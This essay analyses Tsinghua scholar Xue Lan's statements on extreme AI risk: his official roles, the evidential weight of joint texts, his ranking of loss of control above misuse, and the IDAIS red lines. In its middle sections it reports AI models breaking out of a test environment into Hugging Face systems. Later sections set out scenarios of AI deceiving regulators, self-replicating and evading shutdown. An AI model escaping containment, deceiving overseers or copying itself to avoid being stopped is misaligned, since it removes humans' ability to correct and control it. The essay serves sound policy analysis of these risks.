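# Xue Lan on catastrophic and extreme risks from AI

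## Who Xue Lan is and how his statements on AI risk can be read

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a Chinese public policy scholar who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Abroad, he is one of the most familiar Chinese voices on the dangers of advanced AI. He has signed warnings alongside Western scientists, and in late April 2026 he joined a panel on existential risk that US Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. His own views on such risks are harder to establish than this record suggests, because much of the strongest language linked to his name comes from joint texts or other people's summaries.

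### Posts and training

Xue received his doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. According to Schwarzman College's profile *Lan Xue*, he then taught at George Washington University, returned to China in 1996, and helped lead Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, finally as dean. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, where about 80 percent of master's students come from outside China. He is also dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which makes recommendations on Chinese AI rules and studies those of other countries.

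Two other posts tie him to government. The expert committee advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, and in 2021 it published a set of ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. He still headed it in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026). He is also a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. The premier appoints counsellors to an advisory office. They are different from State Councillors, who hold a senior government rank. Xue had access to leaders before he worked on AI. In January 2014, Premier Li Keqiang consulted him and other experts on the draft of the government's work report, according to Tsinghua University's *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014).

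None of this lets Xue commit the Chinese government to anything, so "adviser" describes him more accurately than "official". Fox News called the Chinese guests on the Sanders panel "Chinese AI governance officials", a phrase that Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* quotes above its transcript of the event.

Xue told the panel that he had studied science and technology policy all his life. He is not a machine-learning researcher, so Sanders asked Zeng Yi, an AI scientist, how a system could slip out of human control, and asked Xue whether international efforts were working and how China regulates AI. Xue's speeches also lean towards policy. In a July 2026 speech, translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he compares today's language models to the engines of the first cars, which changed society only once roads,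 driving licences, traffic law and car loans had developed around them.

So he is likely to be most original on why rules lag behind technology and how states might cooperate. He mostly has to rely on others for knowledge of what AI systems can do or will soon be able to do. He also studies crisis management, which probably makes it natural for him to plan for a disaster without first settling how likely it is.

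### The risks in question

*Extreme risk*, the broadest term here, means the possibility of very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI, through large-scale misuse or loss of control. The term comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* that Xue co-wrote. One example would be an AI model helping someone develop a dangerous pathogen.

*Existential risk* is a narrower term, meaning human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, described such a risk at a Shanghai conference in 2024, saying that AI could be a new species many times more powerful than people and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A pandemic that killed millions would be extreme without being existential. Someone can accept that AI could cause an extreme disaster without accepting that it could cause an existential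 one, but accounts of Xue's views often conflate the two.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Xue gave an example in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper (translated by Pekingnology, 2026): AI might enter a cycle of self-improvement without human engineers, and nobody could then know what level of ability it would reach. The Chinese term is looser than this example. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), finds no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI, where authors generally treat it as whatever falls short of control. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July 2026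 AI speech points out.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. The standard Chinese examples of misusers are terrorist organisations and cross-border criminal groups. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) on non-state actors and international security, is about these groups. A terrorist group that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous chemical is misusing it, even though the chatbot may be working as its makers built it.

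Xue uses *systemic risk* to mean the effects of widespread AI adoption on society. Speaking to China Daily (2026), he named effects on employment and income distribution. Self-driving lorries could put drivers out of work even if every lorry worked perfectly and nobody meant any harm.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that it forms part of the words for national security and cybersecurity, and that balancing *anquan* and development is one of Xi's core messages. English speakers who work on "AI safety" are usually thinking of accidents, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean those things, or protecting networks against hackers, or controlling political content.

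That last meaning carries legal weight. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. The standards list 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Sample questions sold as a supplement treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity.

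A general call from Xue for AI *anquan*, or for cooperation on it, is therefore weak evidence of his views on catastrophe unless the context shows which meaning he intends. English translations hide this ambiguity because the translator has to pick one word. His statements are much easier to interpret when he names the danger, as he does with self-improving systems.

### CnAISDA and the Paris launch

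The word also appears in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Xue helped present to the world. CnAISDA is a network of eight Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Safety comes before development in its English name, but after it in its Chinese name. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the difference may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

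Xue chaired the network's launch on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. He introduced it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries, and said it would represent the Chinese side in dealings with them, according to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). A document for the launch called for agreed red lines, meaning things AI must never do or be used to do, and for early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Because the network put those words forward as a group, they are stronger evidence of what Xue was willing to present than of what he would have written alone.

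CnAISDA resembles foreign institutes more in its diplomacy than in its testing. It had no dedicated staff or budget in 2025, whereas Britain's institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that CnAISDA would evaluate AI models itself, though some of its members do. Its standing with the government was also unclear at first. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted after the launch that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, later confirmed that it had government backing. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door session on frontier AI safety in Shanghai, according to I-AIIG (2026).

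Some sources give the wrong founding date for CnAISDA. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, dates the founding to June 2025, but CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025. The error may come from the publication date of a study the memo cites, by Singer and colleagues, which came out that June.

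### What counts as evidence of his views

Xue's own speeches and interviews are the best evidence, but their exact wording is sometimes uncertain. His opening remarks to Sanders, for example, exist in two versions. He sounds worried in Pekingnology's transcript, where AI is a change "that we must learn how to cope with". He sounds welcoming in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), where it is one "that we must try our best to learn how to embrace". Pekingnology's version is probably closer to what he said, because it is a transcript of the event, while the institute's text reads like prepared or tidied remarks. Neither verb is enough to support an argument about his attitude to AI. The July 2026 speech is more reliable because Xue reviewed and revised the English translation himself.

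Xue has also put his name to joint texts, including the *Science* paper and, by mid-2025, two of the three statements that Singer and colleagues count from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts. A signature shows that he found the text acceptable enough to endorse in public. Given his posts, it also suggests that he judged the text politically safe. It does not show that he chose the words, how probable he thinks the danger is, or whether he would put it ahead of other dangers. Groups tend to settle on language that all members can accept, so a signatory's private view may be milder or stronger. Authorship can tell us more, depending on the role. Singer and colleagues name Xue as lead drafter of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that describes AI safety as a global public good, so its argument is more likely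 to be his than a sentence in an open letter with many signatories.

Even summaries by Xue's own institute, I-AIIG, call for caution. Its *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) credits all four panellists with the view that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and not distant science fiction. Xue may well agree, but neither version of his answers contains that claim. He spoke about great uncertainty over AI risks, rules that move too slowly, and rivalry between states.

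Outsiders' attributions are the weakest evidence, and they tend to credit Xue with more specific concern about extreme risks than his quoted words show. MIRI's memo says that Xue, Yao and Zeng have all expressed concern about the "deadly potential of superhuman AI", but it quotes only Yao in support. Its only quotation from Xue is a complaint that international efforts are fragmented. Responsible Statecraft (2026) called him "an AI professor" and reported his verdict on those efforts as if he had named existential risk and rapid job loss. Sanders had asked about "the threat posed by AI", and Xue's answer mentioned neither. Zeng's remark at the panel that Xue had joined him in a statement against building superintelligence is firmer evidence, because it concerns a public act that anyone can check.

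### Can a Chinese expert speak freely?

Even when Xue speaks in his own words, it is unclear how freely he chose them. Colville stresses that the Party wants AI as a source of national strength and puts its political goals first, which seriously constrains companies and scientists. He warns Western readers against assuming that China shares their idea of safety because it uses the same vocabulary. His argument is strong when applied to the state and its standards but weaker when applied to individuals, because a scholar can work under political limits and still fear that people will lose control of AI.

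Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, accepts that prominent people avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat messages when told to. But it argues that experts have considerable leeway where top-level policy is not yet settled, and that what they choose to say there gives some indication of what they think. It also doubts that the warnings are a show for foreigners, because most of those it examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English. Some experts may talk about AI safety to be seen among the world's farsighted thinkers, which the essay considers most likely where their interest is recent and thin.

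Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, write that the experts around CnAISDA "appear genuinely concerned", but that the government probably backed the network mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

Logogram's evidence is about three AI scientists and applies only partly to Xue. Some of his best-known appearances were before an American senator, Bernie Sanders, and in Paris, where he was presenting a body meant to speak for China. The point about domestic audiences has little bearing on those appearances. However, he told his American audience on the Sanders panel that China's regulatory system still had weaknesses and problems, so he was not merely advertising.

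The *People's Daily* interview did address a Chinese audience, but its timing makes it weaker evidence of independent judgement. On 17 July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" of AI, an explicit reference that DigiChina's *Forum* treats as new. The interview appeared at the end of that month, so when Xue named the same danger, it was already an officially approved topic. His praise in the interview for Xi's "vision and foresight" is also expected in that newspaper. His remarks on AI that improves itself without human engineers are better evidence, because they are more specific than Xi's phrase and the interviewer's question about whether a pause in development could work did not require him to raise the subject.

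## How he ranks loss of control, misuse and harm to society

Xue gave his clearest ranking of AI's dangers in the *People's Daily* interview of July 2026. The reporter, Yang Qiaochu, asked whether Xi Jinping's proposals for governing AI responded to existing problems or tried to prevent future ones. Xue said it depended on the risk, and named three kinds: misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk. He called loss of control "the most concerning one", in Pekingnology's translation (2026).

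He also said that misuse and loss of control "have already begun to emerge", while systemic risk is only starting to appear because society has not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale. Many people would reverse this order, treating job losses as a current problem and loss of control as a distant one.

Xue did not explain the ranking in that answer or say how much more loss of control worries him than misuse does. The superlative is a translator's wording, and Pekingnology does not say whether Xue checked this translation, though he did check the one of his Tsinghua speech.

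### What has "begun to emerge"

Xue named no case of AI escaping control, though one was in the news that month. 招, 刘 and 孔 (2026) reported in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* on 26 July that two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Xue may not have known about it when he spoke, since he seems to have given the interview around the time of the Shanghai AI conference, which opened on 17 July.

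Whether such an incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The CISS glossary defines the Chinese word *shikong* (失控) as either a thing no longer behaving according to rules or people's wishes, or people losing the ability to operate and manage it. The OpenAI models clearly broke the rules of their test, but it is much less clear that people had lost the ability to manage them. 郑 (2026) argued in a September commentary, *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, that a few breaches under test conditions do not prove that AI as a whole has escaped control. Xue's remark is plausible if he meant systems that break rules, but it would be startling if he meant systems that nobody can manage. Later in the interview, he treats that second outcome as one people can still avoid.

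A television conversation in August suggests why Xue ranks loss of control highest. According to the broadcaster's summary, 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), people fully understand what nuclear weapons do, whereas AI involves huge unknowns, and a system that improves itself could cross a critical line after which the danger would be uncontrollable. Most of the wording is the broadcaster's, but the reasoning matches the interview. Xue is troubled by how little anyone could know about such a system, and he does not describe a particular disaster.

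Official Chinese documents describe more dramatic scenarios than Xue does. The internet regulator's 2024 safety framework did not rule out future AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xue's account in the interview includes neither self-awareness nor a desire for power. It is closer to the "self-accelerating trend" in a newer Chinese framework that Thorbecke (2026) describes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

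### Self-improvement and the pause

The end of the *People's Daily* interview is easy to misquote because Xue alternates between other people's worries and his own views. Yang had asked whether people should accept a law of physics that an AI discovered and experiments confirmed, but that no human could understand. Xue replied that the crucial question was what relationship people would have with AI. He said people often call it a partnership, by which he meant that neither side is the other's master.

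Yang pointed out that a partner is an agent in its own right, though humanity might still need to keep AI under control. Xue expected people to disagree about that, but said, "My own view is that humanity must retain ultimate control". This fits poorly with the partnership he had just described, because people who keep ultimate control over AI are something close to its masters.

He then reported "growing concern" that the most advanced models have already entered a dangerous phase, and said that more people in the industry are asking whether it is time to pause. He did not say whether he shares the concern. Yang asked, "Could such a pause actually work?"

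Xue replied that "one concern is" the cycle of self-improvement without engineers, again without saying whose concern it was. He stated only the conclusion in his own voice, that nobody could then know how capable the model would become. When Yang remarked that this would take human beings out of the loop, Xue answered, "That is a stage that must be avoided."

So he committed himself to keeping humans in ultimate control and to avoiding AI that improves itself without engineers. He did not say whether such self-improvement is near or likely, what would follow from it, or whether a pause would work. His reply could be an indirect yes, since self-improvement is one reason for wanting a pause, but he may also have been changing the subject.

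He was no more definite in October, in an essay on the state of global AI governance, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026). It mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, fears losing control of frontier models and has called on companies to pause. Xue neither supports nor rejects the call, and goes on to describe what China proposes. A Shanghai television interview with him in July was titled "AI has no pause button", but the programme notice, 看看新闻Knews' *AI没有暂停键，人类如何守住安全红线？* (2026), does not quote him. The title is the broadcaster's and cannot be taken as the answer he did not give to *People's Daily*.

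Xue seems more comfortable with limits on particular developments. When the August programme's host asked how to build a brake for AI, Xue suggested technical red lines similar to the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to 第一财经. A red line against self-improvement without engineers would be narrower than a pause, because companies could keep developing AI until they reached it. But it would be hard to tell when engineers had stopped being involved, because AI could take over a laboratory's work one task at a time while they approved results they understood less and less. The broadcaster's summary does not cover where Xue would draw the line or who would check.

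### Misuse and open models

Xue set out his main argument about misuse in March 2024, on a panel in Beijing with Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Bit Wise (2024) published a machine-assisted translation in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* The panel discussed whether companies should release their models openly, so that anyone can download and change them, or keep them closed and sell access.

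Xue favoured openness. He compared current AI research to basic science, where researchers publish their findings, and thought companies could compete on the products they build from it. He acknowledged the worry that extremist groups would exploit open models, but replied that people who intend to do evil "will always find a way", whether models are open or closed, and that biotechnology carries a risk of misuse too. He thought it mattered more to have a system that prevents and stops abuse, and he wanted regulators to supervise closed models as well.

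He is right that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because criminals can also misuse a service they pay for. But "always find a way" leaves out how many people can find one and how much effort it takes them. A well-funded group with trained chemists might make a dangerous substance without any help from AI. A few angry amateurs probably could not, but they might succeed with a capable model whose safeguards had been removed.

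A bigger problem for his argument is that nobody can recall an open model. Its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, stay on the computers of everyone who has downloaded them. The owner of a closed model can block an abusive customer, fix a weakness or withdraw the model, and a government can order the owner to do so. A government can punish people who misuse an open model, but it cannot retrieve the copies. Experts cited by The Straits Times also warn that people can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. The comparison with biotechnology does not help Xue here, because governments can license laboratories and restrict dangerous samples, which are much harder to copy than a file.

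Regulation would do more if it came before a model's release. At the same panel, Zhang said that any model should pass safety certification first, and that open models are easier to check. Adding his condition would fix much of Xue's argument, but the argument would still depend on tests that find dangerous abilities in advance, including those that appear only after someone has modified the model.

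Open models can also be used for defence. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, after more restricted American models proved less useful. To assess Xue's position fairly, one would have to weigh such benefits against the extra misuse, which he did not attempt at the panel. When the subject first came up, he asked the two AI specialists how to judge the safety of open models.

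In his October 2026 essay, Xue named the dangers more precisely: the use of AI to design chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control. He did not rank them, but wanted all three to be among the first subjects for working groups at the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai that July. He still supported open models, and recommended that China build on the many downloads its models already had by sharing high-quality open models with other countries and training people to use them. He did not discuss whether this could make the weapons problem worse.

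### Adoption as the "central task"

Xue considers loss of control the most concerning risk, though someone who knew only his Tsinghua speech, published on 30 July 2026, would probably not guess this. He was speaking at a conference on the digital economy about why AI had changed so little outside a few industries. In Pekingnology's translation, he criticises "technological determinism", the belief that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it.

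Xue criticises the forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, could arrive within two or three years and that trillions of dollars in growth must follow. He objects that companies have invested heavily in AI and seen returns fall far short of expectations. Several years ago, AI was reported to read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still have to settle who takes responsibility when a life is at stake. Californian officials told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long motorway journeys but unlikely to be adopted quickly, because drivers' unions strongly opposed it.

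These are good reasons to doubt that better models automatically make a country richer. They have little bearing on when AGI will arrive, and Xue does not claim that the date is wrong. A union can keep self-driving lorries off the road, but it has no similar power over a laboratory training a more capable model. AI that improved itself would need computers and electricity long before it needed the public's acceptance. So the slow adoption he describes is a reason to expect systemic harm to come gradually, but not much reassurance about loss of control.

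Xue concludes that the "central task" in the next stage of AI is to build the system society needs to use it. That system includes data centres and power supplies, rules on liability, safety audits, redesigned workplaces and public trust. He also discusses human control, but in the context of work. When organisations divide tasks between people and AI, he wants people to keep the final say.

"Central task" and "most concerning" are compatible, because in the speech Xue is describing what China must do to benefit from AI, and in the interview he is naming the danger that worries him most. The people running a city might fear an earthquake more than anything else and still spend most of their time on housing, though they would change their plans if they expected the earthquake next year. Xue's emphasis on adoption may mean that he does not expect uncontrolled self-improvement soon, or he may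 have kept to the subject of the conference.

The two texts are in tension over speed. Xue told *People's Daily* that a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami" and have an enormous impact in a very short time, whereas earlier societies had decades or even a century to adapt. In the speech, he says that hospitals, unions and unsuitable workplaces hold AI back. He may mean that this slow period will end suddenly, but he does not say so in either text.

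If systemic harm, one of Xue's three risks, is limited because few parts of society use AI heavily, then the adoption he treats as the central task will increase it. The liability rules and audits in the speech therefore matter for safety as well as growth. Xue seems fairly confident that people can manage this kind of harm. In the interview he warned of "cognitive offloading", where people hand their thinking over to AI, but he saw no reason for curiosity and creativity to become obsolete if people keep exercising them. He also said that the wealth AI creates should not go only to the companies behind it.

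His March 2025 call for red lines at the Boao Forum, a conference in southern China, belongs with these nearer harms. In *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’*, an article about lost jobs and data security, Ji reports that Xue suggested clear red lines for AI applications. Such a rule might forbid a particular use of AI in hiring, for example, but would not stop a laboratory from building a system that improves itself. This proposal therefore differs from the nuclear-style red lines he discussed in August 2026, even though the term is the same.

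In a *People's Daily* conversation with two other scholars, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, Xue says countries disagree about, among other things, which red lines to draw and how to understand AI's potential risks. He does not rank the risks there, but he warns that a technical vulnerability in one country could set off chain reactions around the world, and he wants countries to develop safety technology together and coordinate in emergencies. If a failure like that began by accident, with no attacker and no self-improving AI, it would not fit neatly into any of the three categories he later gave Yang, so his scheme may not cover serious accidents.

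### Extinction and probability

The ranking does not show how bad Xue thinks loss of control could be. In the interview, the Tsinghua speech and the October essay, he does not say that AI could wipe out humanity or give a probability of catastrophe. He speaks often and mostly in Chinese, so he may have done so elsewhere. But he passed up at least one good opportunity, at the 2024 panel. After Zhang said that AI "may also lead to human extinction", the moderator asked Xue about safety, and he talked about misuse and regulation. On Capitol Hill, Sanders put the extinction question to Zeng Yi rather than Xue.

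Xue uses his strongest language in the October essay, where he calls a shortage of safety tools a "survival problem" (生存问题) rather than an academic one. By tools he means shared safety standards, joint research, and model tests whose results other countries accept. He has in mind models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale without human help. The phrase shows urgency, but he does not say whose survival is at stake, and large-scale hacking is far less severe than human extinction.

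MIRI's claim about Xue and the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI therefore needs better support. The memo quotes only Andrew Yao for it, and the footnote cites a June 2025 *South China Morning Post* article whose headline refers to one "Chinese AI expert". The memo separately supports its claim about Zeng with his own warning of extinction to the UN Security Council, but it has nothing comparable from Xue. Zeng's remark that Xue joined the statement against superintelligence would have been more relevant, though it would still not show that Xue expects such AI to kill people. The *People's Daily* interview supports the narrower claim that Xue worries about AI improving itself beyond human control and wants to prevent this.

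## How his account of AI risk changed from 2019 to 2026

Before ChatGPT appeared, Xue's work on AI governance dealt only briefly with loss of control, the risk that concerned him most in 2026. At the time, he worried more that society would turn against AI if companies and governments neglected its ordinary problems.

### Small problems and two wheels

In June 2019, the national expert committee that Xue chairs published eight governance principles for responsible AI. Most dealt with matters such as fairness, privacy and shared benefits. The committee also asked for AI that people could control, and in the last principle, on agile governance, it called for continued study of the potential risks of more advanced AI. It did not say what those risks might be.

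Its ethical norms followed in 2021, at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. In a short interview published by Tsinghua University, Xue said that new technologies always run into potential problems. He warned that if people ignore them, small problems can grow into big ones until all of society opposes the technology and it can't develop further. He described innovation and governance as two wheels that drive AI forward together.

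The worst outcome he mentioned was that people might lose a useful technology. The interview was promotional, and he ended it by welcoming viewers to the forum, so his silence about disasters is only weak evidence that he wasn't worried about them. But in an April 2024 speech, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, he recalled that in 2020 "we weren't as concerned" about AGI.

Xue kept his earlier concern throughout. In a July 2026 speech translated by Pekingnology, he argued that AI needs institutions and social trust as well as better models, building on what he had said in 2021.

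### A thin record for 2023

Concern about catastrophic risk spread among leading Chinese computer scientists during 2023, according to a speaker in a China Media Project interview. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on AI more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng Yi signed it and told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, that people were experimenting too early and too aggressively, before they were ready for the risks.

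There is little evidence about Xue himself from that year. The project's own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, does not list him among the signatories of the first IDAIS meeting, held near Oxford that October. But he co-authored *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an early version of the *Science* paper that was put online the same month. So his account had probably begun to change before the spring of 2024, when he made a series of much stronger statements.

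### The Beijing red lines

On 10 and 11 March 2024, Xue attended the second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing. He was one of 24 people who signed its statement, along with Andrew Yao, the Canadian AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and executives from two Chinese AI companies. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories proposed five red lines:

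- AI must not be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people expressly approve and take part. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
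- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of these lines forbid an ability even if the system never uses it, which makes them much stricter than a rule against bad behaviour. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may well have crossed the line on cyberattacks, whatever damage they did.

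To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Countries would need to pass an international audit of their rules to access global markets, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line.

### Bottom lines, as in aviation

Eight days after the meeting, *China Newsweek*, a magazine run by the state-owned China News Service, interviewed Xue. Concordia AI summarised the interview in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Xue said that bottom lines on safety were central to governing AI, and that countries should work on them together because they had "obvious common interests", such as the fear of losing control. He compared the rules he had in mind to civil aviation safety rules. He said national governments could deal with the risks of ordinary use. He also wanted to keep AI from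 extremist organisations, stop AGI from escaping human control, and ban military applications of AI.

The aviation comparison helps explain why rivals might agree. A country gains little when another country's airliner crashes, and some of its own citizens may be on board. But investigators have made flying safer largely by studying crashes, and people might not get the chance to learn from losing control of a very capable AI system. Aircraft are also much easier to count and inspect than copies of a model. The military ban would be harder to negotiate than the other bottom lines, because an army can benefit from a weapon that its rivals lack.

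Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in Beijing and follows Chinese experts closely, judged that these remarks and others he made that month were "probably the strongest public statements" on AI safety he had yet given. He went further in a speech on 1 April, which Concordia's judgement did not cover.

### The April 2024 keynote

Xue began his speech, given at a conference on the digital economy, by discussing China's AI industry. He then grouped the risks of AI by level. AI could harm individuals through discrimination and misinformation. It could harm society by changing employment and incomes, and national security through social instability and military uses. For the highest level, he asked whether AGI might one day become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society. He also wondered what conflicts might arise between "silicon-based and carbon-based civilizations".

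This is the closest he is known to have come to talking about human extinction when speaking for himself. It gives MIRI's claim about him some of the support that its memo lacked. But he raised the danger as a question that "we are all very concerned about", and he did not answer the question or say how likely the danger was.

He spent much more of the speech on how China could catch up with the United States. He said China had more than 130 large language models, but many were foreign open models in a new "shell". He also said that American export controls were cutting off the supply of advanced chips, Chinese investors were short-sighted, and the technological gap had widened. He praised a factory of the machinery maker Sany, where AI had raised efficiency by 185 percent and shortened the production cycle from 30 days to 7.

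So he was still committed to development despite his new concern about AGI. He did not discuss whether a closer race with American companies would make it harder to keep AGI under control. His governance proposals were also familiar: companies should regulate themselves, as in civil aviation and nuclear power, and China and the United States should cooperate.

In an earlier speech at the China Development Forum, which Geopolitechs also covers, he said that the cost of preventing misuse far exceeds the potential harm. He was explaining why misuse is hard to regulate, so he probably meant that preventing misuse costs far more than committing it. Taken literally, his statement would be a reason to do nothing about misuse.

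In the 2024 keynote, Xue spoke of AGI becoming uncontrollable "one day" and said that people were more concerned about direct harms such as breaches of privacy. In July 2025, he attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, where scientists declared that some AI systems already showed an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. In July 2026, he told *People's Daily* that loss of control had already begun to emerge.

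### The *Science* paper

In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, Xue and his co-authors warn that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and that unchecked progress could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Tsinghua University reprinted the paper with a Chinese translation in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024).

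They explain how this might happen. Developers train AI systems with reward signals that rarely capture everything they want, so a system may learn to pursue something else. It could then win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across the world's servers to avoid being stopped. Companies, governments and armies could also give it important roles for the sake of efficiency, in which case it might not need to scheme. This last possibility is the closest to Xue's own field.

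The paper proposes much more specific remedies than Xue usually does when he speaks alone:

- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Outside auditors should have full access to the most advanced models from the start of development.
- Developers should have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.
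- Governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable systems, and to halt their development if worrying abilities appear.

The authors also want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability. This fits well with agile governance. People who expect slow progress can accept such rules because the rules would impose little burden if progress is slow. But the rules depend on tests for dangerous abilities, and the authors admit that current tests cannot reliably rule those abilities out.

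Xue did not say in 2026 whether a pause could work. The fourth remedy is relevant here, because in 2024 he had signed a text that asked governments to be ready to stop the development of particular systems. He may still doubt that the whole industry could pause, which would be much harder to arrange.

The Chinese translation, supplied by Xue's institute and another Tsinghua centre, keeps the warning of extinction but weakens some of the remedies. In it, governments are to "manage" (管理) the development of the most capable systems, where the English has "license". It also omits the call for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. The translation is loose in other places too, so these changes may reflect carelessness rather than politics.

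### Why his account changed

Xue attributes the change to improvements in AI. In the April 2024 keynote, he said that ChatGPT had led experts to believe AGI could arrive much sooner than they had expected. This is plausible but does not fully explain the timing, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 16 months before his strongest remarks. He attributed the belief to "these experts", meaning his co-authors on the *Science* paper. As a policy scholar, he probably learned what the new models meant largely from people who understood them better.

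Contact with those people fits the dates better. He gave the *China Newsweek* interview just after the Beijing meeting and raised the meeting's main concerns. In March 2024 he signed a joint text that set a red line against AI improving itself without human approval and help. In July 2026 he told *People's Daily*, in his own words, that people must avoid the stage where AI improves itself without engineers.

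He signed the Beijing statement but did not adopt all of its positions. It called for government powers to limit the distribution of dangerous models, but he favoured open models in the panel discussion published two weeks later. He may also have gone to the Beijing meeting because he was already worried, in which case the meeting gave him better arguments for a view he had begun to form.

It would be misleading to call this Western influence, because Yao helped convene the first IDAIS meeting and three of Xue's co-authors on the *Science* paper were Chinese. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2020 warning by Fang Binxing, a Chinese computer security expert, that AI systems might harm people to protect themselves. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small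 group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s.

A third possibility is that Xue followed the government. Official language moved in the same direction, but he was ahead of it on some points and behind it on others.

### Before and after officials

Officials had mentioned problems of controlling AI before Xue's remarks in March 2024. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee told AI providers to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. These documents would have made it safer for Xue to raise the subject. But the committee set no concrete tests for such dangers, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Ng, a Concordia AI researcher.

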